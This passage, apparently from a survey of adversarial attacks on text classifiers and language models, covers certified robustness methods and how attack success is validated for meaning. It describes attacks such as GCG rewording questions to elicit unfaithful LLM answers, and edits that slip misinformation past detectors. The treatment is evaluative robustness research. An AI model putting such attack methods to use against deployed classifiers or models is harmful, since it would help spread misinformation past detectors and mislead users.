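If these factors are 0.5, 3 and 2, the constant is 3, and a margin of 2.7 is too small to certify robustness to even one edit. The product allows for every layer amplifying the edit as much as it can, which may never happen for any actual text, so the certificate is safe but often far too cautious.

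Ordinary training produces Lipschitz constants too large to be useful. On SST-2, they averaged 129 for networks with 87.2% accuracy, and LipsLev certified none of the sentences. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, which keeps the network's overall constant at or below 1. Accuracy on the same SST-2 validation data fell to 66.6%.

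They tried penalising large constants instead. With a strong penalty, one set of networks had 56.2% accuracy before attack and 55.7% verified accuracy, which is the share of samples classified correctly and proved to stay correct under attack. The two figures are close only because these networks gave nearly every sentence the same label. A classifier that ignores its input is perfectly robust, so verified accuracy means little unless accuracy before attack is reported too.

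On AG News, networks with 74.80% accuracy before attack had a LipsLev verified accuracy of 38.80% at one edit and 13.93% at two. Certifying a story took about a hundredth of a second, compared with 29 seconds for trying every possible one-character edit. On a collection of real and fake news articles, networks with 95.9% accuracy had a verified accuracy of 88.9% at one edit, 56.3% at three, 24.1% at five and 4.3% at ten.

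LipsLev does not extend to Transformers such as BERT, because their Lipschitz constants have no upper limit. Most Transformers also group characters into tokens, so one edit can change several tokens. The 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* likewise describes LipsLev as a method for convolutional classifiers.

### Bounding the attackable share from both sides

An attack gives a lower bound on how many samples have a successful edit, and a certificate gives an upper one. Let $A$ be a model's accuracy before attack, $R_k$ its accuracy under an attack with at most $k$ edits, and $V_k$ its verified accuracy at $k$. Let $c_k$ be the share of all samples that the model classifies correctly but that some edit within $k$ would flip. The attack has flipped a share of $A - R_k$, so $c_k$ can't be smaller than that. A sample with a successful edit can't have a valid certificate, so all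 the samples in $c_k$ must be among the correctly classified ones without a certificate. Together,

$$A - R_k \le c_k \le A - V_k.$$

The attackable fraction defined at the start also includes samples that the model classified wrongly before the attack. The lower bound still holds, but the upper bound becomes $1 - V_k$ because verified accuracy does not cover wrong predictions.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked a set of networks with Charmer and certified the same networks with LipsLev. At $k = 1$, they also tried every permitted edit, up to 85,686 per news story. For each dataset, the table uses the version of LipsLev with the highest accuracy before attack. The figures are percentages of all samples.

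| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | Lower bound, k = 1 | Exact, k = 1 | Upper bound, k = 1 | Lower bound, k = 2 | Upper bound, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8 | 12.6 | 12.7 | 36.0 | 28.3 | 60.9 |
| SST-2 | 70.0 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 55.4 | 39.3 | 69.2 |
| Fake news | 100 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| IMDB | 74.6 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 43.2 | 14.8 | 68.7 |

At one edit, Charmer found almost every text that any edit could flip. The wide gaps arise because the certificate failed to verify many robust texts. On IMDB, it left 43.2% of all reviews in doubt, although an edit could flip only 7.1%. At two edits, trying every pair took too long, so some of the gap may come from pairs that Charmer missed. The fake-news bounds are tight, but they are based on only 50 articles.

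Abad Rocamora and colleagues also adapted an older certificate, interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each part of the network can take. On IMDB, it lowered the upper bound at one edit from 43.2% to 13.1%. But the adapted version works only at $k = 1$, and it has to run part of the network on every permitted edit, which took longer than checking the edits directly.

Shorter texts, in which one character is a larger share of the whole, were harder to certify. In the exhaustive check, the AG News stories that withstood every single-character edit averaged 248 characters and the others averaged 221, so the difficulty isn't just a weakness of LipsLev.

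An attack's lower bound and a proof's upper bound can be combined only if they come from the same model. At one edit, Charmer flipped 64.02% of the SST-2 sentences that BERT had classified correctly, or 59.2% of all sentences. LipsLev's upper bound on SST-2 is 55.4%. Combining the two would put the true share above 59.2% and below 55.4%, which is impossible. LipsLev's bound applies to a small network trained to change its scores slowly, not to BERT.

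### Certificates that delete words

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, certify RoBERTa by a different method, randomised smoothing. They delete each word with a fixed probability, classify the remaining text, and repeat this 1,000 times. The most frequent label is the prediction. The certificate covers this voting classifier rather than RoBERTa alone, and an edit is the insertion, deletion or replacement of a whole word.

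Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ words and the deletion rate is $p$. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove all the replaced words, and the classifier sees the same remainder as it would have seen from the original. The attack can therefore lower the winning label's share of the votes by at most $1 - p^r$ and raise a rival's by the same amount. If $\mu_1$ is a lower limit on the winner's share and $\mu_2$ an upper limit on the runner-up's, the winner stays ahead as long as $\mu_1 - \mu_2 > 2(1 - p^r)$. Solving for $r$ gives the certified radius

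$$r = \left\lfloor \log_p \frac{2 + \mu_2 - \mu_1}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

Huang and colleagues prove that insertions and deletions can do no more damage than replacements, so the same radius covers all three. With a deletion rate of 0.8 and shares of 0.95 and 0.03, the fraction is 0.54 and the logarithm is 2.76, which rounds down to a radius of 2. They estimate the shares from 4,000 further random deletions. Each certificate holds with 95% probability, whereas LipsLev's certificates have no such chance of error.

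The deletion rate $p$ limits the radius, however confident the classifier is. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only $\log_p 0.5$, which rounds down to 3 at a rate of 80%, 6 at 90% and 13 at 95%. In the table, LUN and SatNews are datasets for detecting unreliable and satirical news.

| Dataset | Words per text | Deletion rate | Accuracy, RoBERTa alone | Accuracy, CERT-ED | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
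|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 | 13 |

On spam and LUN, at least half of the texts reach the largest radius the method can give at that rate. IMDB reviews are about as long as the emails, but their median radius is only 2. A review's sentiment can depend on a few words, and random deletion often removes them.

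A radius in words converts roughly into one in characters. Most character edits change one word, but adding a space inside a word or removing one between two words counts as two word edits. A radius of 2 words therefore covers any one character edit, including the space edits that the typo correctors failed to fix. With CERT-ED, at least half of AG News stories have such a radius. Even if all of CERT-ED's wrong predictions were among them, its verified accuracy at one character edit would be at least 43%, compared with 38.80% for LipsLev. CERT-ED's accuracy before attack is also much higher. This compares two defended systems and doesn't tighten the bound on either.

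Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied CERT-ED's predecessor to LipsLev's own networks, deleting 90% of the characters. On AG News, accuracy before attack fell from 74.80% to 48.20%, and verified accuracy at one edit fell from 38.80% to 4.60%. On SST-2, verified accuracy rose from 14.57% to 22.40%. CERT-ED retrains its classifier on texts with words deleted. Abad Rocamora and colleagues don't mention doing this, and a lack of retraining may explain part of the loss on AG News.

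Published attacks don't give a matching lower bound for CERT-ED because they don't stop at the certified radius. At a deletion rate of 90%, TextFooler lowered the voting classifier's accuracy on AG News from 92.0% to 56.1%, and RoBERTa's from 94.5% to 22.1%. The median certified radius at that rate was three word edits, and those flips may have taken many more. Some other results show only that an attack was slow. On SatNews, accuracy stayed at 93.2% under CLARE because every attempt reached the ten-minute limit, and Huang and colleagues count a timeout as a failed attack.

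The later paper *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) lets the deletion rate vary with the length of the text, since long texts can lose more words and still be classifiable. This makes the proof harder, because inserting or deleting a word now also changes the deletion rate. The paper reports that the median number of edited texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. The gain looks much smaller when counted in word edits. CERT-ED's median certificate on SatNews covers about $10^{55}$ texts at a radius of 8, or nearly seven orders of magnitude per edit. For texts and a vocabulary of similar size, 30 orders would correspond to four or five extra word edits.

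*CluCERT* (2025) certifies the robustness of large language models, but only against word replacements. It compares texts position by position, so its guarantee doesn't cover an attack that inserts even one word.

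## Checking meaning after the attack and grading each success

Counting character edits gives an exact limit but doesn't show whether a successful attack kept the text's meaning. Researchers can test for that during the search, by discarding every candidate that breaks a similarity limit, or afterwards, by checking the finished text and no longer counting the attack as a success if the meaning has changed. A search may try thousands of candidates per text, so its limit has to be quick to compute. Researchers usually use the cosine similarity between sentence vectors, even though sentence encoders often rate sentences with opposite meanings as similar. A final check runs only once per text, so it can be slower and stricter.

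### When a tighter search limit gives more valid results

In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio combine the two. They gave a language model a passage and a question about it, and used attacks to reword the question. An attack succeeded if it changed the model's answer from faithful to the passage to unfaithful. The model writes an answer instead of choosing a label, but the constraints work the same way. During the search, a rewording had to keep a minimum cosine similarity to the original question. At the end, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, checked for mutual entailment, meaning that each version of the question implies the other.

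They varied the search limit for one attack, GCG, on two 1-billion-parameter models, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2. The passages came from the FaithEval test set and deliberately contradict common knowledge. All the figures in the table are shares of the questions attacked.

| Minimum cosine in the search | Gemma 3, raw success | Gemma 3, rejected | Gemma 3, final success | Llama 3.2, raw success | Llama 3.2, rejected | Llama 3.2, final success |
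|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.067 | 1.000 | 0.846 | 0.154 |
| 0.80 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.143 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.083 |
| 0.85 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.071 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.077 |
| 0.90 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.077 |
| 0.95 | 0.933 | 0.867 | 0.067 | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.000 |
| 0.99 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.167 |

At a limit of 0.75, the attack seemed to work on every question, but on Gemma the final check rejected 93.3% of the rewordings. On both models, the tightest limit gave the lowest success rate before the final check and the highest after it.

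Loosening a threshold can never lower the true attackable fraction, but it can lower the measured success rate because the search returns only one text per sample. Suppose two edits of "The acting is superb" flip a classifier. "The acting is terrible" has a cosine of 0.88 with the original and lowers the positive score most, while "The acting is sumptuous" has a cosine of 0.96 and lowers it less. If the search requires a cosine of at least 0.85, the attack returns "terrible", the final check rejects it, and the review counts as a failure. With a minimum of 0.95, the attack returns "sumptuous", which passes. With a minimum of 0.98, it finds nothing.

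The true fraction depends on whether any permitted text both flips the label and passes the check. The experiment checks only the one text that the search returned, and a looser limit can make the search return an invalid text instead of a valid one.

The low figures at loose limits understate how many questions had a successful and valid rewording, because any rewording that meets a limit of 0.99 also meets one of 0.75. If the runs used the same questions, at least 20% of them had such a rewording on Gemma within the 0.75 limit, even though the attack returned one for only 6.7%.

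An attack could avoid this loss by checking each successful candidate and continuing the search if it fails the check. Sharma and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding for GCG, but two other attacks in their paper use a language model to check equivalence during the search. On FaithEval, they reached final success rates of 31.0% and 44.8% on Gemma and 33.3% and 34.6% on Llama. GCG reached 22.2% on Gemma and 27.3% on Llama in a larger run at the 0.99 limit. The attacks also propose different rewordings, so the timing of the check may explain only part of the gap.

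The threshold comparison is small. Its rates are consistent with 14 or 15 questions per row for Gemma and 12 or 13 for Llama, so a final success rate of 0.200 means three questions and 0.067 means one. Over both models, about 5 of 27 attacks passed at 0.99, compared with about 10 of 135 at the other limits. Chance could explain this gap, especially since the researchers chose 0.99 because it did best. The evidence for a high rejection rate at loose limits is much stronger.

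The final check makes mistakes too. Two people judged 150 random examples using the same instructions as the language model. Their agreement with the model on equivalence, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.680 and 0.639, close to their agreement with each other, 0.634. But the reported precision and recall imply that the model accepted roughly 20% of the pairs that one annotator rejected and 15% of those that the other rejected. At the looser search limits, fewer than one in ten raw successes passed the check, so errors at these rates could account for every success that passed. GCG's worst rewordings are probably easier to reject than an average pair, so errors may be rarer there.

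One of the paper's examples shows such a mistake. In a question about a company's stock, GCG changed "total number of shares" to "total number per share". The model then replied that it couldn't answer, and the attack counted as a success.

### A similarity score from 1 to 10

In *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), a language model rates the similarity of the original and edited texts from 1 to 10 during the search, and the attack accepts only texts at or above a threshold. The paper describes the threshold as a way to trade success against closeness to the original. The attack gets at most eight rounds of feedback, so a higher threshold makes it less likely to find an acceptable text.

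The experiments used GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, each as both classifier and judge. The table compares success rates at thresholds of 5 and 7. LIAR is a collection of political statements rated by fact-checkers, and the experiments used only blatantly false ones.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, at least 5 | GPT-4o, at least 7 | Llama 3, at least 5 | Llama 3, at least 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 48.5% | 51.5% | 62.9% | 40.6% |
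| Hateful tweets | 94.6% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 96.6% |
| Toxic comments | 73% | 69% | 88% | 80% |
| LIAR | 70.9% | 59.5% | 100% | 100% |

Most of these differences are hard to separate from noise. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4o's success rates at the same threshold of 7 are 75.0% on toxic comments and 65.5% on LIAR, about six points higher than here. The 22-point drop on spam messages with Llama is too large to dismiss as noise.

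Llama also left the middle of the scale unused. It gave dissimilar pairs a 1 or 2 and similar pairs at least a 6, so thresholds of 3, 4, 5 and 6 all admit the same texts. Sultana and colleagues chose 6 for Llama and 7 for GPT-4o.

They prefer this score to embedding distances because it can detect a reversed meaning. For two sentences that call a project a complete success and a complete failure, the USE cosine was 0.82 and BERTScore 0.96, but GPT-4o rated their similarity at 1. They also accept a rewritten spam message that keeps the phone number and the request to call, although its USE cosine with the original is only 0.29, which is too low for most embedding limits.

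They did not measure how well the scores agree with human ratings. When they read the results, they found that Llama had given high scores to short fragments of the original messages, and that some edited news items contained invented scenarios but still scored as similar. Many hateful or toxic texts also became milder. In one published success, the false claim that a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee became the claim that he supported it. The success rates above 90% on hateful tweets therefore probably overstate the classifiers' errors.

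### Asking whether the label still fits

A more direct check is to ask another model for the label. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, gave GPT-4o the successful edits from five attacks on BERT and counted how often it assigned the original label. If $X_{\text{adv}}$ is the set of successful edits, $y$ the correct label of the original text and $E(x')$ GPT-4o's label for the edited one, the consistency rate is

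$$\text{CR} = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{adv}}|}\sum_{x' \in X_{\text{adv}}} \mathbb{1}\left[E(x') = y\right].$$

The first column of figures gives GPT-4o's accuracy on the unedited texts, which shows how often it errs without any attack.

| Dataset | Unedited | HLA | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 91.5% | 60.6% | 66.1% | 65.5% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
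| AG News | 89.4% | 79.0% | 82.1% | 75.5% | 73.2% | 87.4% |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 92.6% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 92.6% | 94.7% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 61.0% | 88.8% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 91.9% |

All five attacks have the same success rate on each dataset because they start from the same flipped texts and bring them closer to the originals. On IMDB, that rate is 87.3%. Multiplying it by the consistency rate gives the share of reviews that an attack flipped while GPT-4o still assigned them the original sentiment. This share is about 53% for HLA and 80% for LBA. On short film reviews, the same calculation reduces LBA's success rate from 90.7% to about 60%.

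Guo and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to label 50 edited texts from each attack on short film reviews and IMDB. The volunteers' average accuracy was within about four points of GPT-4o's consistency rate in all ten comparisons, and both were far lower for HLA on IMDB than for the other attacks. This supports the check only indirectly, because the volunteers saw texts from attacks with a larger query budget and the paper doesn't compare the two sets of labels text by text.

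A text can keep its label and still be badly damaged. GPT-4o assigned the original topic to 87.4% of LBA's edited AG News stories but rated only 15.5% of them as fully understood. A few surviving words may be enough to identify a story about sport.

### BODEGA: a grade in place of a cut-off

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, dispense with the threshold. They study classifiers that detect misinformation, and argue that there is no easy way to choose a limit that guarantees the original label still applies. Their benchmark, BODEGA, gives each successful edit a grade for closeness instead:

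$$B(x, x') = \mathbb{1}\left[f(x') \ne f(x)\right] \times \text{Sem}(x, x') \times \text{Char}(x, x').$$

The first factor is 1 if the edit changes the classifier's prediction and 0 if it doesn't. Sem is the BLEURT score for similarity of meaning, clipped to between 0 and 1. Char converts the Levenshtein distance to a similarity by dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1. An attack's overall score is the average over all attacked texts, with failures counting as 0.

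In an invented example, two attacks target 100 texts. The quality of an edit is the product of the two similarities, and for simplicity, all of an attack's successes have the same quality.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts flipped | 90 | 50 |
| Meaning similarity | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Character similarity | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Quality of each success | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Success rate with a minimum quality of 0.5 | 90% | 50% |
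| Success rate with a minimum quality of 0.8 | 0% | 50% |
| BODEGA score | 0.49 | 0.47 |

With a cut-off of 0.8, attack B wins easily because none of A's edits qualify. By the BODEGA score, A comes out slightly ahead.

The score and the threshold curve are closely related. If $f(t)$ is the share of texts that an attack flips with a quality of at least $t$, the average score is the area under that curve:

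$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} B(x_n, x'_n) = \int_0^1 f(t)\,dt.$$

A BODEGA score is therefore a success rate averaged over every possible cut-off. A cut-off of 0.1, which would admit almost any rewriting, counts as much as one of 0.9. Two attacks can have the same score but very different curves of success rate against cut-off, and only the curves show which attack flips more texts at the cut-off that matters for a given purpose.

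### What the scores found

Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks on four classifiers: an LSTM, BERT, and two versions of Gemma, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The four tasks were recognising hyperpartisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. The table shows results for five of the attacks on hyperpartisan news, averaged over the classifiers. SCPN paraphrases whole sentences.

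| Attack | BODEGA score | Articles flipped | Meaning similarity | Character similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 0.56 | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Genetic | 0.38 | 81% | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| BAE | 0.36 | 60% | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.25 | 33% | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| SCPN | 0.00 | 82% | 0.09 | 0.02 |

By success rate alone, SCPN would rank second, although its output has almost nothing in common with the original articles. The score corrects this without requiring a cut-off, but it also gives BAE and the genetic attack similar scores. If every success had its attack's average quality, a cut-off of 0.4 would leave the genetic attack at 81% and BAE at 60%. Raising the cut-off to 0.55 would reduce the genetic attack to zero and leave BAE unchanged.

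BERT-Attack also had the highest score on false claims (0.57) and rumours (0.25), while the genetic attack scored highest on propaganda (0.49). Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. When an attack had to make a false claim pass as credible, the best score was 0.41 against BERT, 0.50 against the smaller Gemma and 0.52 against the larger one. Both Gemma models were also easier to attack than BERT on propaganda and rumours. Hyperpartisan news was the exception, where the best score was 0.57 against BERT and 0.31 against the larger Gemma.

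To test the score, the researchers read the 20 highest-scoring edits from each task, 80 in total, all by BERT-Attack against the LSTM. They judged that 82.5% had kept the meaning well enough for the original label to apply. The failures included 8 of the 20 rumours and 5 of the 20 claims. One edit made a claim false by changing a single character, turning a film's date from 1986 to 1987, and still scored among the best. Since the researchers read only the highest-scoring edits, the valid share among ordinary successes is probably lower.

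### Later results and human judges

Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, describe a competition that ranked six teams by BODEGA score. They added a task on COVID-19 misinformation and a RoBERTa classifier trained to resist attacks. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, by one of the teams, compares BeamAttack with the winning entry, OpenFact. Against RoBERTa on hyperpartisan news, BeamAttack flipped 100% of the articles and OpenFact 99%, but OpenFact had the higher BODEGA score (0.83 versus 0.67) because its edits stayed closer to the originals. The older BERT-Attack scored 0.38.

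Neither the original benchmark nor its score limits the number of queries. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) adds a limit, citing estimates that social media platforms accept 10 to 100 posts per user per day.

The competition's organisers also had people compare successful edits from the fact-checking task with the originals. Two annotators judged each pair, and a third settled disagreements. According to the *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, 318 edits kept the meaning, 246 changed it and 116 made no sense, so fewer than half of these successes were valid. The annotators' kappa was 0.52, so many cases were debatable.

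The human and automatic rankings disagreed at both ends. BeamAttack scored 0.82 on fact-checking against RoBERTa, slightly above OpenFact's 0.80, but people gave its team the lowest rating of the six teams. SINAI, the team with the lowest BODEGA score, replaced letters with look-alike characters, and people rated its edits highly for preserving content.

Part of BeamAttack's high score may come from how BODEGA evaluates fact-checking texts. Each text consists of a claim and the evidence for or against it, and BODEGA averages the meaning similarity of the two parts. If an attack leaves the evidence unchanged, that part scores about 1, so the average stays near 0.5 or above even if the attack completely reverses the claim.
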